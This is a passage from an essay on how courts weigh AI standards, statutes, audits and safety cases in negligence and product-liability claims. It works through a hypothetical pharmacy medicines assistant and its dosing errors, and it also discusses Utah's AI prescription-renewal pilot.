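The survey is better as a guide to the arguments than as a measure of who wins. Hurwitz and Lu say that the sample is not comprehensive and is too small for econometrics, and it leaves out unreported decisions. They also gave their case summaries and outlines to ChatGPT, which looked for patterns and drafted the main sections for them to revise. At least one mistake seems to have survived their revision. A footnote cites an "Estate of Hicks v. Church Ins. Co.", which appears to merge two cases that the article cites separately elsewhere. A lawyer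 should read each case before relying on it.

The main finding is still believable because it matches Hand's reasoning and other scholars' accounts of the law. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) write in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability, and generally treat failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence.

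Failing a standard can be stronger evidence than meeting it when most firms, careful or not, meet it. Suppose half of all firms are careful, and that 90% of careful firms and 60% of careless ones meet a certain standard. A firm that meets it then has a 60% chance of being careful, while a firm that doesn't has a 20% chance. If instead the standard is new, and only 10% of careful firms and 5% of careless ones have adopted it, a firm without it has a 49% chance of being careful, so a jury can infer almost nothing from its absence.

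Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary frameworks such as NIST's AI Risk Management Framework already carry legal force, because American courts ask what practice was reasonable. Hurwitz and Lu are more cautious, arguing that custom is persuasive largely because it reflects an industry's experience, and that new AI standards have little experience behind them. Both views seem partly right, since a published framework can show that a precaution was known and possible even if no one has yet shown that it works.

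### A standard that arrives after the injury

Hurwitz and Lu draw a checklist from their cases. It covers what a party wants the standard to prove, where the standard came from, whom it applies to, when it appeared, what type of claim is involved, how reliable the expert who uses it is, and whether a statute gives it extra force.

Suppose a standards body publishes a standard in November 2026 that forbids medicines assistants to state a dose when the patient's prescriptions are unavailable. The woman who took methotrexate every day in April would want a jury to see it, because her assistant answered after a failed prescription lookup.

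The standard would be poor evidence of what the chain should have known in April. In *Fillingane v. Siemens* (2002), the Mississippi Supreme Court held that a technical standard published in 1975 could not by itself prove what was widely known in 1974. A draft that the chain's engineers had received in 2025 would be stronger evidence for the woman.

She could more easily use the standard to show what was feasible. In *Sappington v. Skyjack* (2008), a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to help show that a safer design was feasible. The woman could likewise argue that the chain could have blocked doses after a failed lookup. But *Sappington* was a product case, and in a negligence case she would still have to show that a careful chain would have taken that precaution in April.

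The chain might reply that the standard applies to companies that build models, and it only deploys one. Courts have similarly excluded workplace safety rules from suits against machine manufacturers because those rules bind employers. The chain's argument is weak if the standard covers whoever designs the finished assistant, since the chain wrote the assistant's instructions and dose filter.

Lawyers for the woman and the chain may also argue about who wrote the standard. One court in the survey trusted ISO standards partly because of how ISO develops them. In another case, evidence raised doubts about whether a standards committee represented a broad range of interests. If five AI vendors wrote the November standard without pharmacists or patients, meeting it would be weaker evidence of care.

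The date is harder to determine for software, because a manufacturer sells a forklift once but the chain supplies a new answer to every patient. If the assistant gave the same advice in January 2027, the standard would be two months old and the chain would need a reason for not having acted on it. Hurwitz and Lu leave open which date courts should use for a system that changes continuously.

A firm's departure from its own safety policy can also be evidence of negligence if the departure increased the risk. Claims in its advertising can be used against it too. In *Herrera v. Sherrill* (2023), the court let an expert testify that a company had promoted its compliance with a standard without testing for it. A chain that advertises its assistant as "tested to international standards" should therefore have the test results.

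Compliance may help more against punitive damages, because several courts have treated it as evidence that a defendant did not consciously disregard danger. It does not guarantee that a defendant will win at trial. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the judge let Tesla use an industry standard that classifies levels of driving automation, but the jury still found the company partly responsible.

### What the main AI documents examine

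The phrase "complies with AI standards" can describe very different work. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for AI management systems, the policies and routines an organisation uses to identify risks, assign responsibility, keep records and correct problems. An outside body can certify that an organisation follows it. Hurwitz and Lu stress that the standard describes a management system, not a single measurable safety property.

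ISO/IEC 42119-2, a technical specification from 2025, gives an overview of how to test AI systems, and ISO planned other parts of the series on subjects such as red teaming. NIST's draft AI 800-2, published in January 2026, covers automated benchmark tests of language models, from choosing and running a benchmark to analysing and reporting the results.

The AIUC-1 standard comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that links certification of AI agents to insurance. An auditor checks the controls of the firm seeking certification, and testers try to make the agent misbehave. They repeat the tests at least every quarter.

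| Document | What it examines | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's procedures | Published in December 2023; open to certification |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Methods for testing a system | Overview published in 2025; a firm should check the stage of each other part before citing it |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Methods for benchmark tests of a language model | Voluntary guidance, first issued as a draft in January 2026 |
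| AIUC-1 | The firm's controls and the agent's behaviour | Private certification scheme, revised regularly |

Suppose the chain holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate when the assistant recommends daily methotrexate. The certificate is some evidence that the chain had a process for finding such errors, but the jury can't learn from it how often the assistant makes them. The chain also chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, so it may have included its warehouse forecasting and left out the assistant.

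The testing documents help a firm run a good test, but they don't set a tolerable rate of dangerous doses. A chain could follow every recommendation, report the results accurately and still release an assistant that had failed. AIUC-1 comes closest to certifying behaviour, but its quarterly tests only sample that behaviour, so a clean result can't rule out rare failures.

One evidence file can draw on several of these documents. A management certificate may help show that somebody had authority to stop the release, and a benchmark report may help show what that person knew.

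### Statutes that change who must prove what

Breaking a law can be much stronger evidence of carelessness than ignoring a voluntary standard. Under negligence per se, breaking a safety statute can establish breach if legislators meant the statute to protect people like the person injured from the kind of harm they suffered. The classic example is driving at night without lights. But in *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), New York's highest court held that treating a patient without a medical licence did not by itself show that the treatment was careless. A pharmacy that missed a filing deadline under an AI law could similarly argue that the missed deadline did not show that it used the model carelessly.

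Obeying the law is usually only the minimum for reasonable care. Federal law can occasionally block a state injury claim, such as some claims about medical devices that have gone through the FDA's most demanding review. The pharmacy's assistant has not gone through that review, so the chain would not have this protection.

Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, a high-risk system that meets harmonised standards listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements those standards cover. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not trigger this presumption on its own. Most of the European standards are unfinished, and the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The presumption concerns compliance with the Act, and Hurwitz and Lu point out that its effect on injury claims will depend on each country's own law.

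A few American states have gone further for ordinary products. Michigan presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if its product met the relevant federal standards, but the injured person can rebut the presumption. Texas has a similar rule, and in *Toyota v. Reavis* (2021) a state appeals court allowed a family to rebut it with evidence that a federal car safety standard was inadequate. Michigan once protected makers of FDA-approved drugs almost completely, but it later repealed that law.

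Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, and would have presumed such care if they followed the Act's rules. The Act had no private right of action (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026), so patients could not have sued under it. It also concerned discrimination, so it would have had little bearing on a wrong dose given to everyone alike.

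The Act never took effect. On May 14, 2026, Colorado's governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which focuses on transparency and consumer rights. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* explains that the new law drops the duty of care and that only the attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. As of late November, it was still due to take effect on January 1, 2027 (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reported in May that a legal challenge by xAI could delay it.

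An early version of California's SB 813, summarised by Plural Policy, would also have created a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care for some developers sued over injuries or property damage. The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 contains no such presumption. Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an audit performed to a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from AI. Hurwitz and Lu found courts doing something close to this without a statute.

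The clause may have little effect at first. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, but a state agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide how to choose approved auditors and which standards to consider. The clause can help plaintiffs as well as defendants. If an audit found that the assistant ignored failed lookups and the chain did nothing, the injured woman would offer the audit to the jury.

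### When the product is defective but nobody was careless

A product liability claim depends on whether the product was defective, while a negligence claim depends on whether someone was careless, so the same certificate can be useful in one and useless in the other. In *Sullivan v. Werner* (2023), a scaffold case, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could not use compliance with industry standards or government rules to defend its design under the state's risk-utility test. The court reasoned that such evidence shifts the jury's attention from the product to the manufacturer's conduct. Many other states admit compliance evidence in design cases, and California allows evidence of industry custom for limited purposes.

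Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. A pharmacy chain that sells an assistant under its own name could count as the manufacturer. Member states must put the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

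Under the directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets. The court then presumes that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of injury.
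- The claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use.

A court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can rebut all of these presumptions. According to the directive's recitals, the rule about mandatory requirements covers products that lack legally required logging ability, so a missing log could help prove a defect.

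The testing file would still help the chain in such a case. A well-designed test could help show that the assistant was as safe as people were entitled to expect, and logs could show that a patient received different advice from what she remembers. But proof that the chain spent $105,000 on a careful test would not be a defence if the assistant was defective.

Courts have not settled whether bad advice from an assistant counts as a product defect. Under the previous directive, the EU's top court ruled in 2021 that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Under the new directive's recitals, information is also not a product. A claimant would answer that the assistant is software that generated the advice.

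The EU had also proposed an AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. It would have given claimants access to evidence and a presumption of causation in some cases. As Kierans and colleagues note, the EU abandoned it in early 2025, so negligence claims over AI remain mostly a matter of national law.

### Outside auditors, assessors and insurers

An outsider's report is generally more believable than a firm's own, but how much more depends on what the outsider could see and publish. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028 and will cover companies that build the most advanced models, so the pharmacy's vendor might need one but the pharmacy would not.

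California's audits are voluntary. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. An approved auditor may charge the firm it assesses a market rate. The fee can't depend on the result, but the auditor still wants to be hired again. The law defines a covered audit as an assessment of the controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law, so an audit could be thorough without measuring any doses.

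Two leading developers have given outside evaluators access by agreement. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes Anthropic's arrangement, which gives six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

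OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each assessor works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

These reports could help the pharmacy choose a vendor, but a favourable one would help it much less in court. The assessors study the developer's models and practices, and are unlikely to have seen the pharmacy's leaflets, prescription lookup or dose filter. The pharmacy should also check whether the agreed scope covered its own concern, and whether the report identifies what the developer redacted.

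Patients may have trouble recovering damages from a careless auditor. In 1995 the House of Lords held that a body that had passed a damaged ship as fit to sail owed no duty of care to the owners of cargo lost when the ship sank. Three years later, in *Perrett v Collins*, the English Court of Appeal held that an inspector who certified a light aircraft did owe a duty to an injured passenger. A patient with liver damage is more like the passenger than the cargo owners, but no court has applied either case to an AI auditor.

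Insurers have a reason to be strict that auditors lack, because they pay when they misjudge a risk, but this incentive ends at the policy limit. An insurer that covers at most $1 million has little financial reason to distinguish a $2 million disaster from a $20 million one. Federal Rule of Evidence 411 also bars using insurance to prove that someone was or wasn't negligent, so a company can't argue to an American jury that it must have been careful because an insurer accepted it. The test results behind the policy may still be admissible if a witness can explain them.

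### The dispute over safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a firm from some or all liability if it meets stated conditions. A regional pharmacy chain would benefit from knowing in advance what it has to do. Without a safe harbour, it might spend $105,000 on a test, only for a jury to decide that it should have run a different one. A safe harbour could also weaken firms' incentive to avoid looking for faults, if it required them to test and disclose the results.

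Kierans and colleagues favour a version of this bargain. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the liability of American nuclear operators, and suggest that capped liability could encourage AI developers to seek certification under strict documentation rules. They acknowledge that a cap does not limit the damage itself. If a certified model caused harm above the cap, victims or taxpayers would bear the rest.

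Van der Merwe and colleagues think legislatures should be careful about letting compliance protect developers. Regulators may know less than the companies they regulate, update their rules too slowly and give in to lobbying. Ordinary negligence law also gives firms a reason to do more than the rules require. Kierans and colleagues cite researchers who found that Japan's nuclear governance before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance procedures.

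A complete safe harbour could cost patients more than it saves the pharmacy chain. Suppose the chain's limit of five serious failures a month became an official one. Hand's formula would still require the $2,000 filter, because halving those failures prevents $12,500 in losses. But if meeting the limit gave the chain full immunity, it would save $2,000 by leaving the filter out, and its patients would bear the $12,500 in losses.

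A rebuttable presumption avoids most of this problem, because the injured person can still point to the filter. But it may add little protection for the firm, because a negligence plaintiff already has to prove carelessness and will probably lose without evidence of a better precaution, as in *Walters*. The presumption would matter mainly in close cases, or if judges demanded unusually strong evidence to overcome it.

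The case for full immunity seems weak while the standards are this new and mostly describe procedures. A narrower presumption of reasonable care is easier to defend. A legislature could limit it to the kinds of failure that an independent tester had measured in the finished assistant, and end it whenever the vendor replaced the model. The chain would then have a legal reason to test again after each update, and the presumption would not weaken the claim of a patient harmed by an untested kind of failure.

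## A worked evidence file for a pharmacy assistant

Nobody has enacted that narrower presumption, so the pharmacy chain still has to persuade a jury with its own records. A jury will struggle with test reports, logs and certificates unless someone explains how they fit together. Engineers in dangerous industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states its assumptions.

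### Where safety cases come from

*Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) traces the idea of a safety case to a series of disasters, including the Windscale reactor fire of 1957 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026).

Hawkins's own example is an insulin pump. The top claim is that the pump is adequately safe for routine use. Hawkins defines "pump", "adequately safe" and "routine use", then supports the claim with a smaller claim about each hazard, such as dangerously low blood sugar. Hawkins divides the smaller claims further until each rests directly on evidence.

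AI developers have adopted safety cases. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research subject in 2024. Feakins and colleagues complain that in much of this work, the argument that a finished model is safe rests on tests finding nothing wrong with it. Aircraft engineers also rely on their design decisions, and treat testing as one part of the argument. This matters for a negligence defence because a jury will judge design decisions too.

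*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 112 studies and presents reusable templates. It points out that aircraft software stays frozen after certification, while a vendor can change an AI model without the system's owner knowing. An AI safety case therefore needs regular updates.

A bad safety case can be worse than none. In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan. In his official review, Charles Haddon-Cave called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish", as Hawkins recounts. According to *DesCert* (2022), the safety case distracted from the simple requirement that fuel and ignition should not meet outside the combustion chamber. The MIT Energy Initiative cites the review as evidence against safety cases themselves, because they had created a "culture of paper safety".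 But Haddon-Cave found that a competent safety case would have saved the aircraft.

The most serious general criticism of safety cases is that they invite confirmation bias. Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe will tend to collect evidence that it is. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject some objections to safety cases but accept this one as credible. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends a documented search for doubts that could defeat the argument, and describes a "countercase", which argues that the safety case's top claim is false.

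### The claim and its records

Suppose the chain withdraws its assistant after the methotrexate injury, rebuilds it and releases it again in stages from September. Ordinary code now looks up each dose and writes the sentence that contains it. The assistant gives no dose if the prescription lookup fails, and a pharmacist approves the riskiest answers. The chain states that the assistant is for adults asking about their own medicines, in English or Spanish, in conversations of up to 20 messages.

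The file's top claim is that the chain took reasonable precautions against foreseeable serious harm in that use. An engineer's safety case would normally claim that the assistant is safe, but this claim is about the chain's conduct because that is what negligence law judges. The chain still needs evidence about the assistant to support the claim.

| Claim | Record, date and owner | What it proves | What it leaves open | Likely attack |
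|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chain looked for serious hazards | Hazard log, opened July 1 and updated monthly; clinical safety officer | Which dangers the chain considered before release | Dangers nobody thought of | Three pharmacists wrote the list in one afternoon |
| The released version met its limits | Test plan, July 15, and results, August 28; head of testing | A serious failure rate below 1 in 10,000 on the test questions, at 95% confidence | Questions unlike the test, and whether the model recognised it | A language model did most of the grading |
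| The safeguards work | Proof and review of the dose code, August 10, and planted-error results each quarter; lead engineer | The code never writes a dose above the listed maximum | The wrong drug, a wrong table entry, or changes to the sentence afterwards | The code and the pharmacists rely on the same reference table |
| Live performance stays within the limits | Random reviews and graded logs, monthly; a pharmacist outside the product team | How often the assistant fails with real patients | Very rare failures, and a new fault's first few days | The grader comes from the same vendor as the assistant |
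| The chain responds to problems | Complaints register and signed decisions, dated as they happen; chief pharmacist | What the chain knew, when it knew and what it did | Complaints that branch staff never entered | Any entry without a response shows that the chain knew and did nothing |

The role of clinical safety officer comes from English practice. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* describes one standard for makers of health software and another for organisations that deploy it. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, the officer's work may include running hazard workshops and reviewing the hazard log and safety case report. These standards don't bind an American pharmacy, and they were written for more predictable software. In *We need to act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, Khozam (2025) objects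 that they assume a system behaves consistently and that testing reveals every risk.

The August test covered 52,500 conversations and found no confirmed serious failure. It needed more than the 41,600 conversations calculated earlier because the chain depends on two uncertain quantities, the failure rate and the share of failures that the grader catches. Using a separate 95% limit for each could leave a combined risk of error of nearly 10%. The chain therefore uses a 97.5% limit for each, which requires about 52,100 conversations.

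The chain also pays a pharmacist from outside the project to write the countercase. She starts with the hazard log, which lists wrong doses and dangerous combinations but nothing about when to take a medicine. *Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* gives her examples from HIV treatment. ChatGPT's output included the advice that patients could take ainovirine with meals, though they must take it on an empty stomach. Output from another model, Doubao, gave the recommended gap between rilpivirine and antacids as two hours, when the correct gap was four.

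Hawkins lists several ways to answer a challenge like this. The chain can rebut it, change the system or the argument, add evidence that its process was sound, show that staff control the problem in daily use, or monitor for it. Here the log is clearly incomplete, so the chain adds timing errors to it and tests for them before release. The chain keeps the challenge in the file alongside the correction. A plaintiff's lawyer may quote the challenge, but it is also the best evidence that someone tried to prove the chain wrong.

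The chain should not put a single percentage on the whole argument. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reports little evidence that any method for doing so would give trustworthy results in practice. The chain could calculate a confidence bound for the failure rate because it drew a sample, but it has no sample for estimating how many hazards the workshop missed.

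### A mixed-up drug name

In March a 68-year-old woman asks how much hydroxyzine to take. Her prescription for this antihistamine is 25 mg at night. The model passes the name of a blood pressure drug, hydralazine, to the dose table, and the code returns that drug's usual dose of 50 mg four times a day. She takes eight times the prescribed amount of hydroxyzine, falls and breaks her hip.

The chain can show the jury that her question was within the stated use, that the hazard log listed confusable names, and that the release test included them. By the end of February, the assistant had handled 200,000 live conversations with five confirmed serious failures, none involving a mixed-up name. Allowing for failures that the grader missed, the upper bound on the serious failure rate is about 0.008%, which is still within the chain's limit.

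Her lawyer can accept all those figures and still argue that a cheap precaution would have prevented this failure, even though the chain met the limit. The chain also can't excuse the answer by saying that everyone knows models make odd mistakes. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) argues that a record of erratic behaviour doesn't excuse a person, or the people responsible for a model.

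The obvious precaution is to compare the drug's name with the woman's prescriptions, and the chain had tried this in August by blocking doses for any drug missing from the patient's list. The check stopped 3% of correct answers, or 1,500 a month, mostly to people asking about over-the-counter medicines or prescriptions from other pharmacies. The chief pharmacist rejected the check and recorded why.

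The woman's expert proposes a narrower check, which would stop an answer only if the missing drug's name resembles one on the list. It would send about 50 answers a month to a pharmacist, costing $175 a month. Apart from the cost of building it, the check would pay for itself if it prevented one $5,000 failure every 28 months. Omitting it is therefore hard to justify under Hand's formula, and the chain has to explain why it tried only the broad version.

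A jury could reasonably decide either way. The chain still has a stronger case here than in the two incidents below, because its tests covered this use and the dispute is about only one precaution. If the chain had also tried the narrow check and found that the check missed most mix-ups, it would probably win.

The record of the rejected check might also anger the jury. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, gave car accident cases to almost 500 people eligible for jury service. They awarded punitive damages more often if the company had weighed risks against costs, and they awarded larger amounts when the company had put a higher value on safety. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, replied that this was unsurprising after the controversy over Ford's decision against an $11 safety alteration to the Pinto. The pharmacy's lawyers should expect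 the $5,000 figure to cause similar trouble. The chain's real reason for rejecting the broad check was that 1,500 patients a month would lose a correct answer, which is easier to defend than a dollar total.

Under one proposed reform, the chain might not need to discuss the check. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes a test from the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis that treats an AI as reasonable if it causes less harm than the weighted average for all the people and AIs doing the same task. The assistant could well pass if pharmacists on the phone make serious errors twice as often as it does. The woman would then lose her case even if the missing check would have cost the chain almost nothing, which seems a good reason for courts to keep asking about specific precautions.

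### An update nobody announced

Suppose instead that on a Monday in May, the vendor replaces the model behind the version it had promised to keep fixed. The contract requires 30 days' notice, but the vendor gives none. On Tuesday evening, a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to the assistant that he has been doubling his dose by mistake and now has black stools, a sign of internal bleeding. The assistant tells him to skip a dose and mention it at his next appointment.

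Engineers later ran the same conversation through the new model 200 times, and in 60 of those runs it failed to send him to hospital. The old model had sent him to hospital in all 42 runs of a nearly identical test in August. If the old model had also failed 30% of the time, the chance of 42 good answers would have been about one in three million. The update therefore very probably caused the failures, and the August results are weak evidence of how the model that answered him behaves.

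The chain can no longer rely on its release test, so its defence depends on how it prepared for changes. It used a fixed model version, had a contract requiring notice of changes, and ran 200 test questions every night. On Monday night 27 questions failed, up from the usual 20 or so but below the 33 that would have started an investigation. A check with that threshold would catch a change this small on only about one night in eight.

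The man's lawyer will say that the chain should have expected an unannounced update, since Lee and colleagues and many others had warned about such updates. The contract term was also an ordinary precaution. Advisera's *Purchasing information* (2022) quotes the ISO 13485 clause that calls for a written agreement, where applicable, that suppliers will give notice before such changes. According to MedDeviceGuide, the FDA cited device makers for lacking these agreements under its earlier rules. Those rules don't govern the pharmacy, but they make it harder to argue that the contract showed unusual care.

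The lawyer's better argument is that only four of the 200 nightly questions described an emergency, even though the chain had classed a missed emergency as a serious failure. With 100 emergency questions, a jump from almost no missed referrals to about 30 would have been obvious on Monday night. The extra questions would have cost very little, since asking and grading them is automated.

The chain has a respectable defence for what happened on Tuesday evening, and may persuade the jury to place much of the responsibility on the vendor. The same injury three weeks later would be much harder to defend, because the monitoring of live conversations should have triggered an alert by then.

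### Two complaints about one word

The code writes its dose sentences in English, and in Spanish conversations the model translates them. It usually does this correctly, but occasionally it produces "tome 1 tableta once al día", leaving in the English word "once", which means eleven in Spanish.

A customer's daughter reports this at a branch in March, and another customer reports it through the app in May. Neither patient has taken any extra tablets. Staff enter both complaints in the register as "translation, low priority", apologise and close them. In July a man takes eleven blood pressure tablets in a day and spends a week in intensive care.

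The chain could say that it received two complaints about this in about 400,000 conversations, and that nobody had been hurt. The release test included Spanish conversations and found no serious failures. The chain might also argue that the man was partly at fault because the label on his bottle said one tablet a day, which could reduce his damages in many states.

These arguments are weak because the chain could easily have found the fault. An engineer could have searched the log for Spanish answers containing "once" in an hour, and a search after the injury turned up 64. The automated grader had passed all 64 as small language errors. The mathematical proof of the dose code did not prevent the fault either, because it covered the English sentence, which the model then changed. To fix the fault, the chain only had to store a Spanish version of each dose sentence, and a translator could have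 written these in a day.

The complaints register shows that the chain knew about this error four months before the injury. An hour's search at that point would very probably have prevented the injury. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that product liability courts have long admitted a company's internal safety reports to prove knowledge or foreseeability.

The rest of the file makes the neglect look worse, because it shows that staff reconstructed each of the five earlier serious failures and phoned the patients the same day. The chain therefore can't claim that it lacked the people or tools to investigate. The large release test is still evidence of some care and might help the chain defend against punitive damages, but it doesn't rebut the charge that nobody looked into two reports of the same dangerous sentence.

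### A smaller file for a shop chatbot

Most deployers don't need this much evidence. Suppose the chain also runs a chatbot that answers questions about opening hours, stock and returns. If 1% of its 50,000 monthly answers are wrong and each error costs a customer $5 on average, customers lose $2,500 a month in total, so spending $105,000 on a test would make no sense.

A few pages might be enough: a short hazard list, a test of 299 conversations with no failures, the name of whoever reads the complaints, and a note of how they responded. Shop staff could grade the test. The chain should still correct a wrong returns policy as soon as a customer reports it, since this costs almost nothing and Air Canada lost a case over a similar error.

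The main danger is that customers will ask a pharmacy chain's shop chatbot about medicines. The chain should make the chatbot pass those questions to the medicines assistant or a pharmacist, and test this handoff separately. Focus groups run by NHS England widely supported matching requirements to risk in this way, with stricter rules for high-risk uses.

### A larger file for an agent that prescribes

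In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI chatbot from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The state agreed not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic if the company follows a contract with safety and privacy terms. That agreement does not by itself protect Doctronic from a patient's lawsuit.

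According to Healthesystems, doctors review renewals for the first 250 patients before a pharmacy receives them, and renewals for the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) instead describes 250 reviews for each category of medication. Under the first account, if the 250 renewals were spread evenly over 192 drugs, doctors would see little more than one per drug. Even 250 reviews without a serious failure would rule out only an overall serious failure rate above about 1.2%.

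The early results don't support letting the agent work alone. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors agreed with 91% of the agent's recommendations to renew over the first five months. Acting alone, the agent would have sent out about one renewal in eleven against a doctor's judgement. Many of these disagreements may have been harmless. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an update written about three months after launch, says that none of the disagreements reported by then had been rated above "minor-to-moderate risk".

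An opposing expert would certainly mention that Doctronic's own doctors did the reviewing, though the state has begun an independent review. The choice of overseers has also caused a dispute. Perrone (2026) reported in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* that none of the five AI specialists on the board overseeing the pilot was a doctor, and that 11 members of the state's medical licensing board had asked for a halt.

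If the pharmacy's assistant could prescribe, its file would need everything in the table and a record of what the assistant may do on its own. Utah's pilot bars the agent from issuing new prescriptions or handling controlled drugs. The pilot's file also includes an outside red-team report, which found possible weaknesses under deliberate attack. The pharmacy would need to enforce similar limits in code, log every prescription sent, and have a tested way to cancel one before the patient collects it.

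The file would also need evidence about each patient over time. *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents* points out that an unchanged system can become unsuitable as a patient's condition changes. A renewal that was safe in January may be dangerous in June if the patient's kidneys have begun to fail. The article proposes a "trajectory safety case", which covers when the agent must give up authority, who reviews its actions and how quickly they must respond. A release test can't show that someone checked this patient's kidneys in June, so the file would need a dated record of that check.

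In October Utah went further and authorised an AI system to issue initial prescriptions for acne, with a doctor reviewing every case, according to KLIF's *Can AI Prescribe Medicine?* (2026). As long as doctors review every case, the file has to show that they have the time and information to catch mistakes. If the state later lets the system prescribe alone, the developer will need much stronger evidence about how often the system is wrong.
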